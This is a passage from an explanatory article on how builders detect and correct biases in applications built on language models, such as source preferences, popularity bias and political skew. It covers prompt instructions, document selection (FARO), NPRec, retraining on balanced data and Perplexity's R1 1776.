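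A ban on disfavouring any viewpoint can conflict with truth-seeking. A summarizer that reports no link between vaccines and autism disfavours the view that vaccines cause it, and the clause doesn't rank the two principles. The executive order's wording is also contentious, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Someone who regards diversity policies as ordinary fairness would be unlikely to call that neutral, while someone who thinks models already promote those policies might see the order as restoring balance. The budget office left the example out when it restated the principle.

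### Do chatbot scores carry over to a summarizer?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political even-handedness in late 2025. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A model graded the replies for faults such as expressing political opinions, covering only one side and declining to engage. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, Anthropic sent models pairs of requests from opposing sides of an issue and checked whether the replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

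These tests measure how a chatbot responds to someone who raises a political topic. A news summarizer's skew lies mainly in which facts it keeps from an article and how it words them. A model could treat requests for liberal and conservative essays equally and still leave out the government's side when summarizing reports on a strike.

In the earlier experiments, adding retrieved documents changed both the models' political skew and how often they refused, which suggests that a bare model's scores are an unreliable guide to how it will behave in an application. But those experiments didn't involve summaries. A direct test would run several models with published even-handedness scores in the same summarizer, on the same articles, and check whether they rank in the same order as their published scores.

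### Who should do the testing?

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for splitting the work of making AI fair between the companies that supply models and those that deploy them. They would not require providers to guarantee fair outcomes, partly because researchers still understand too little about how training decisions affect later applications. Removing a bias can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that can't produce racist language may be unable to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home.

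Raman and colleagues want providers to study which biases survive fine-tuning, or to release enough information for outsiders to do so. They also want providers to disclose which companies use their models. Otherwise, when an application discriminates, the provider and the builder can each blame the other. The disclosure would also help auditors find people who face the same error from several products built on the same model. Builders would disclose how people use their applications and how the applications personalize answers, and would test the applications before and after release.

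Providers should do some of the testing, even though only the builder can test the finished product, because the provider doesn't have the builder's prompt, documents or template. A provider can run a test once and share the results with thousands of builders, including small firms that couldn't afford to run it themselves. The provider also knows when the model has changed. These results can help a builder rule out unsuitable models and decide what to test, even if they can't show how the application will behave. They would be more useful if providers tested common tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering from five documents, and repeated the tests for every version.

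### When the backbone is unknown

Disclosure about a base model doesn't help builders who don't know which one they are using. Many start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) points out that sharing platforms such as Hugging Face let uploaders name the model theirs came from, but don't require it and can't verify it. An uploader can leave out the parent model or name the wrong one without meaning to deceive anyone.

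Ogawa and colleagues' method tries to recover the family tree. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it should inherit the increase. For each fine-tuning task τ, the method compares a possible parent *f* with a model *m*:

δ_τ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f).

S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct output for an example, and a higher value means a better fit. If *f* is the parent of *m*, δ should be large only for the task that turned *f* into *m*.

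Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on legal questions to make model A, then fine-tunes A on medical questions to make model B. With invented numbers, the values of S might be:

| Model | Legal examples | Medical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| A | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| B | −1.3 | −1.0 |

The medical value rises by 0.8 from A to B and the legal one barely changes, so A looks like B's parent. Both values rise sharply from the base model to B, which suggests that the base model is a more distant ancestor. The medical value falls by 0.8 from B to A, so A probably doesn't come from B. The method scores every pair of models this way and picks the tree with the highest total.

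In tests on 25 small trees, the method identified the correct parent for 74% of models when given the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would have been right at most 17% of the time. But the method requires a list of every fine-tuning task used in the tree and assumes that no model is missing. It also needs an interface that returns probabilities for text the user supplies, which many closed models don't offer. It best suits a builder who has paid a contractor to fine-tune a particular model on the builder's own examples and wants to check that the contractor used that model.

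*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' weights instead. Its method also aims to expose developers who falsely claim that someone else's model descends from theirs. The researchers have in mind a trusted authority that could obtain the weights through legal channels, so the method is better suited to ownership disputes than to a builder's routine checks.

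Even a builder who knows exactly which models a model was derived from learns only which habits to look for, because later tuning can change them, as it did with the source preferences of the two Llama versions.

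## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A builder who has traced a distortion to the underlying model can add instructions to the prompt, change the text the model receives, retrain the model or replace it. Many of the cheaper corrections work only if the builder already knows which way the output is skewed, and switching models can undo them. Retraining can remove a habit almost completely, but it costs more, and the training data can introduce a new skew.

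### Instructions in the prompt

Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes almost no effort, but a general appeal for fairness may not work. In tests by Khan and colleagues, telling models not to favour any news source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

Instructions that named a goal worked better. In another test, GPT-4.1 Nano chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. When told to prioritize delivery, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%, but price had less influence on its choices. Unlike "Do not be biased," which doesn't identify the association to ignore, these instructions told the model what to look for in the listings.

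Song and colleagues compared general and specific instructions on the same shopping task. The user wanted a product within a certain price, but neither of the two listings showed a price. One listing came from a shop the model preferred and the other from a shop it avoided, and both met the same requirements. The general instruction said that a product's web address had no relation to its price. The specific one said that the avoided shop usually sold cheap products. In a third version, the researchers gave no instruction but added the same acceptable price to both listings. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product, and by how many percentage points each change raised or lowered that rate.

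| Backbone | Preferred shop chosen | General instruction | Specific instruction | Price added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | −1.1 | −17.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | +1.0 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | −0.6 | −7.4 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | +1.3 | −22.5 | −2.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | −0.1 | −11.8 | −28.3 |

The general instruction made almost no difference. The specific one reduced the preference in every model, by 7 to 23 points, but only GPT-5.4 nano came close to an even split, at 51.7%. Qwen still chose the preferred shop 73.9% of the time.

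To write the specific instruction, a builder has to know which shop the model avoids, and that differs between models. GPT-5.4 nano avoids eBay, while GPT-5.6 Luna prefers it. Telling nano that eBay is usually cheap would offset its skew, but if the builder later upgraded to Luna and kept the old prompt, the same sentence would probably strengthen Luna's preference for eBay.

The corrective instruction may also contain a false claim. In the experiment, the shop the model avoided was always described as cheap, whatever it charged. In a real product, this could lead the model to recommend the more expensive of two items. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction counteracts the preference without removing its cause.

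General warnings sometimes help. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the best of several options. In the shopping and hiring tests, the best option met every requirement and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added a flattering claim, such as a high sales figure, to one of the weaker options. In shopping, this lowered the model's accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, but by only 8.5 points when the system prompt warned the model to guard against bias and put quality first. In hiring, an invented endorsement from an authority lowered accuracy by 8.5 points without the warning and 2 points with it.

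The warning probably worked here because the task had a right answer and the model could check each option against the requirements. When the task is to choose the article with the highest journalistic standards, the model has much less to check, and the skew comes from what the model already associates with each outlet. A warning could also make a model discount real, useful sales figures and endorsements, so a builder should test it on cases where such claims should count.

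### Asking a recommender for variety

The obvious way to counter popularity bias is to ask the model for a diverse list. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, using Qwen-max and a small Llama model with film and book ratings. The models often still chose popular films, but from different genres.

The researchers counted the least popular 80% of each catalogue as niche, and measured what share of niche items appeared in at least one user's recommendations. Asking for diversity raised this share from 1.3% to about 5% for films with Qwen-max, but lowered it from 3.6% to between 2.1% and 2.7% with Llama. For books, Qwen-max recommended a wider range of niche titles but placed relevant ones lower in its lists.

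Giving the models data worked better than giving them a goal. The researchers' own prompt, FairLRM, marks which items are popular, indicates whether the user mostly chooses popular or niche ones, and instructs the model to recommend more of that kind. With this prompt, Qwen-max covered 6.2% of niche films. The ranking score, which is higher when the first relevant film appears nearer the top, rose from 0.078 to 0.452.

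The improvement on films doesn't show that FairLRM serves people with niche tastes. Only 9 of the 138,493 people in the film collection counted as niche users under the main definition, so most of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps the information about each film's popularity. In a separate comparison using Qwen-max, a prompt with popularity ranks alone covered 4.5% of niche films, and adding a request for diversity reduced this to 2.4%. A builder needs records of what people watched or bought to write either prompt, so a new shop with no customers couldn't use them.

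### Changing what the model reads

Some distortions arise because the model fills a gap in its input with an assumption. Supplying the missing price reduced the model's preference for its favoured shop by 3 to 28 points (last column of the shopping table). The builder can do this without knowing which shop the model favours or adding a dubious claim about prices to the prompt.

This correction and the specific instruction worked best on different models. Qwen3.5 27B's preference fell by 22.5 points with the instruction and 2.8 with the price, while Tulu's fell by 11.8 with the instruction and 28.3 with the price. A builder therefore has to try both on the model the application uses. The missing facts can also be hard to get. An application may have to open each product page or pay for a data feed, which makes every search slower or more expensive, and some pages don't give the information.

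A builder can also hide web addresses and shop names while the model chooses, then restore the links before the user sees the results. Hiding them weakened source preferences in the live-search experiments. Like adding a price, this works even if the builder doesn't know which way the model's choices are skewed.

But hiding the source also hides any legitimate reasons to prefer it. This matters more for medical questions than for choosing between two established shops selling the same kettle.

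### Choosing documents that offset a skew

If answers stay skewed even when the retrieved documents are balanced, a builder can choose documents that lean the other way. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents an algorithm for this called FARO. It uses the linear equation described earlier, which has a weight for each document position and a constant for the skew that remains with balanced documents. Once a builder has estimated the weights and constant for a backbone, FARO can predict how skewed the answers will be for any set of documents without running the model.

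FARO looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted skew within a tolerance, which the researchers set at 0.1 in either direction. The difficulty is that the skew is an average over all the questions, so the best choice for one question depends on the choices for every other. FARO gets around this by adding a penalty or bonus to each document's score:

score = relevance − (μ/N) × w_p × a

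Here N is the number of questions and w_p is the weight of position p. For political questions, a is +1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one. The number μ sets how strongly the score favours one side. A negative μ favours conservative documents and a positive one favours liberal documents. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Choose a value of μ.
2. For each question separately, assign documents to positions so that their total score is as high as possible. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, does this exactly.
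3. Add up the relevance of the chosen documents and predict the overall skew.
4. Repeat with other values of μ. The researchers tried 81, from −20 to 20.
5. From the selections whose predicted skew is within the tolerance, keep the one with the highest relevance.

Suppose there are 200 questions, and a position with a weight of 0.4 could go to a liberal document with a relevance of 0.85 or a conservative one with 0.82. At μ = 0 the liberal document wins. At μ = −20 each score shifts by 0.04, which lowers the liberal document to 0.81 and raises the conservative one to 0.86. The choice changes at μ = −7.5. If the liberal document's lead were 0.20 instead of 0.03, the choice wouldn't change until μ = −50. FARO therefore changes documents first where this reduces relevance least.

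The table shows results on political questions, where negative scores mean a liberal skew. In the last column, 1 means FARO used the most relevant of each question's 20 candidate documents, and 0 means it used the least relevant.

| Backbone | Documents | Skew before | Skew after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
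| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | −0.135 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | −0.35 | +0.05 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | −0.365 | +0.08 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | −0.38 | +0.14 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.88 |

With three documents included, the measured skew ended within the tolerance in 8 of the 12 political settings. The same was true in 9 of the 12 gender settings, where most of the skew came from a collection with more documents about men. With Llama and two documents, for example, the gender skew went from −0.80 to +0.02, and relevance fell to 0.89.

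The failures came from wrong predictions. For Gemma, the equation evidently predicted that the most relevant documents would already keep the skew within the tolerance, so FARO did not replace them. The measured skew was outside that tolerance. With two documents, the correction overshot for Qwen and produced a conservative skew.

Choosing the documents for the whole set of questions took less than half a second in these tests. Estimating the weights takes much more computation. With five documents, it required 48,600 answers to the political questions for each backbone model, and a builder would have to repeat this after changing the model. Document mixes chosen with the same weights also produced less skew than ordinary retrieval on a second set of political questions. Every document also needs a label for the side it takes, which is easy with the paired statements in this experiment but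 much harder with pages from the live web.

Even when FARO works, it can give the reader unbalanced evidence. In the invented policy tool described earlier, a neutral answer required 65% of the documents to be conservative. Anyone who opened the citations would find a one-sided selection, chosen to offset a leaning in the model that they can't see.

Someone could argue that most people read the answer and never open the sources, which is a good defense of this approach in a tool that shows only an answer. If the sources are part of the product, balanced documents and a backbone model with a weaker leaning would be better, even if some skew remained.

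### Separating a user's tastes from popularity

For recommenders, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, describe a correction called NPRec that also leaves the backbone unchanged. (This is a different team from the one that studied the length of titles.) It puts short descriptions of the user's tastes, called guidelines, into the prompt. The method has three stages:

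1. A language model reads many people's histories and writes guidelines that explain their choices. The system groups similar ones into a shared pool.
2. A small separate network scores how well each guideline fits a given user and item. It then scores the guideline again with the details of the user and item blanked out, so that only the item's popularity remains.
3. The system subtracts the second score, multiplied by an adjustable factor, from the first. The guidelines with the highest remaining scores go into the prompt.

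The second, counterfactual score estimates how well a guideline would fit if nothing were known about the user. Suppose "enjoys big superhero films" scores 0.8 for someone and 0.7 when the user's details are blank, while "enjoys slow family dramas" scores 0.6 and 0.1. Popularity explains most of the superhero guideline's score but little of the drama guideline's. Subtracting the counterfactual scores with a factor of 1 leaves 0.1 for the superhero guideline and 0.5 for the drama guideline, so the system uses the drama guideline.

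The researchers asked models to choose from 20 items, two of which the user had chosen. When NPRec replaced an ordinary prompt, the share of GPT-3.5's first choices that were one of those two rose from 23.7% to 36.3% for films, from 20.4% to 26.0% for music and from 26.7% to 30.9% for books. The subtraction accounted for much of the gain on films. Without it, the share of chosen films that appeared in the model's top two fell from 34.7% to 25.3%. For music and books, leaving it out lowered the same measure by 2 points or less, so the guidelines seem to have produced most of the gain there.

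Other methods reduced the popularity of recommended items more than NPRec did. Li and colleagues compared NPRec with D²LR, a fine-tuning method, using Qwen3.5 4B as the underlying model for both. Judging by average log popularity, the typical film NPRec ranked first had about 1.7 times as many viewers as D²LR's. NPRec's recommendations were more accurate, though, and covered a wider range of unpopular items in all three collections. The comparison left out the untreated model, so it doesn't show how much popularity bias NPRec removed.

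NPRec suits a builder who rents a closed model, because only the small scoring network needs training. The builder still needs purchase or viewing records to train it. The builder can also use an expensive model once to write the guidelines and a cheaper one to make the daily recommendations.

### Retraining on balanced examples

Retraining can remove a source preference more completely than any of the prompts did. Before training, three small models chose Amazon's product over an equally good one from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress between 53.7% and 62.7% of the time. Song and colleagues then gave them the preference training described earlier. When Amazon's name appeared on the better product in exactly half the training pairs, the preference nearly disappeared, and the models chose Amazon's product between 49.7% and 51.9% of the time.

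How often the models chose Amazon after training depended on how often its name had been on the better product in the training pairs. When that share was 80%, they chose Amazon 78% to 82.5% of the time. When it was 20%, they chose Amazon only 17.7% to 25.3% of the time. A builder who trains on real purchases could therefore strengthen a source preference unintentionally. Before training, the builder should count how often each important source appears on the better item.

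If one shop really is better, balancing the data also prevents the model from learning that the shop's name is a useful clue when a listing is incomplete. Balancing Amazon against three rivals doesn't guarantee that the model will treat hotel sites or publishers evenly, so the builder would have to test those separately.

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can help, but less reliably. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on 50 hiring cases with written explanations of why the best candidate was best, then tested them on 150 other cases. Training raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 68.7% to 76.7% when a weaker candidate had an invented endorsement, but left it at 60% when a weaker candidate's file contained irrelevant remarks.

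Retraining can make a model more accurate overall while leaving it just as easy to distract. Without the irrelevant remarks, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.7% after training, but the loss caused by the remarks grew from about 13 points to 17. With only 150 test cases, that increase could be chance, but there is no sign that training reduced the weakness. A builder should compare this loss before and after retraining, as well as overall accuracy.

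### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025, the AI search company Perplexity used retraining to correct a much larger model, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released the reasoning model with downloadable weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek had tuned R1 under constraints required by the state. The model often refused to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or answered with the Chinese government's position.

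The problem also affected questions that were only partly political. eWeek describes Perplexity's example of a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. An investor could ordinarily ask this, but a model that avoids the subject of Taiwan can't answer it properly. Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

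Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's account of the work. Experts listed topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier, which found user prompts on those topics. The company then collected answers to these prompts and fine-tuned R1 on them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the work covered about 300 topics and 40,000 prompts, and that Perplexity did not disclose where the new answers came from.

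Perplexity named the result R1 1776 and published its weights. According to OpenRouter's *R1 1776*, the model works offline, without Perplexity's search. The correction was therefore in the model's weights and didn't depend on search results to supply information missing from R1's answers.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* page describes a set of more than 1,000 questions in several languages, which human annotators and language-model judges used to measure how often a model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitized answer. To check for side effects, Perplexity also compared R1 1776 with the original model on standard tests and reported that its maths and reasoning were as good as before. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* names four of these tests: MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They cover general knowledge, reading and mathematics, so they would be unlikely to reveal a change in how the model frames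 an issue or how confident it sounds.

*R1dacted* (2025), an outside study, tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that the original model had censored and found none of the original's censorship patterns. But one judge model rated only about 38% of the answers factually accurate, and another about 42%. These ratings are uncertain because language models made them and many of the subjects are disputed, but a builder who counted only refusals would have seen no sign of a problem.

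Perplexity's approach fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes what its examples cover. The training questions covered topics on which R1 had refused to answer or repeated official positions, so its habits on other subjects probably changed much less. Whoever or whatever wrote the new answers also chose what to include and how to frame it. Without knowing the source, outsiders can't tell whether the retraining introduced a bias of its own. A builder who attempts a similar correction should record where the replacement answers came from and have people with different views review a sample.

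Others have changed R1 without retraining it on new answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a method that finds the parameters most associated with censorship and removes them by editing or compressing the model. The method's developers report that the model then answers political questions without refusing and performs almost as well as before on standard tests. The paper concludes that R1's censorship could be removed, but that it was not just a surface layer hiding a neutral model.

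These methods require access to the weights, and most builders can't afford even ordinary fine-tuning of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. With a closed model, a builder often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a separate filter the provider runs. If it comes from a filter, fine-tuning won't remove it.

### Changing or mixing backbones

A builder who can't correct the underlying model can replace it, but then has to redo everything fitted to the old one, including instructions written for it, the weights for choosing documents and any correction to its confidence scores.

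The replacement model may also have the same skew. Song and colleagues examined the 20 most frequent sources in each of three kinds of search. Most models agreed in clearly favoring or disfavoring 32 of these sources, and all twelve leaned the same way on 27 of those 32. If overlapping training text is the cause, as Khan and colleagues suggest, switching to another company's model may not help.

Mixing backbones doesn't remove a skew they share. If a travel application sent each request to one of the twelve models at random, Booking.com would still have an advantage of about 11 percentage points over an average source, and Facebook would have a disadvantage of about 39 points, based on the models' average scores in the live-search experiment.

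Taking a vote can make a shared skew stronger. If three models each choose the preferred shop 70% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent, at least two of them will choose it in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

of cases. The vote therefore favours the shop 78% of the time, at three times the cost of using one model. If the models always make the same choice, the figure stays at 70%. Voting does help when each model is usually right and their mistakes are independent, but here it reinforces the preference in the same way that it would reinforce a correct answer.

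Using a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. If both models make the same mistake, the second is likely to approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this with model judges.

Splitting requests between two models can cancel a skew on average if the models are skewed in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 nano's score for eBay is −18 and GPT-5.6 Luna's is +23, so sending half the requests to each would give an average of +2.5. But each user would still get results from a model that either avoids eBay or favours it. To give every user a more even choice, the application would have to run both models on each request and combine their selections, which means paying for two answers. The developer would also have to measure both models first, because two models chosen only because different companies made them would more likely be skewed in the same direction.
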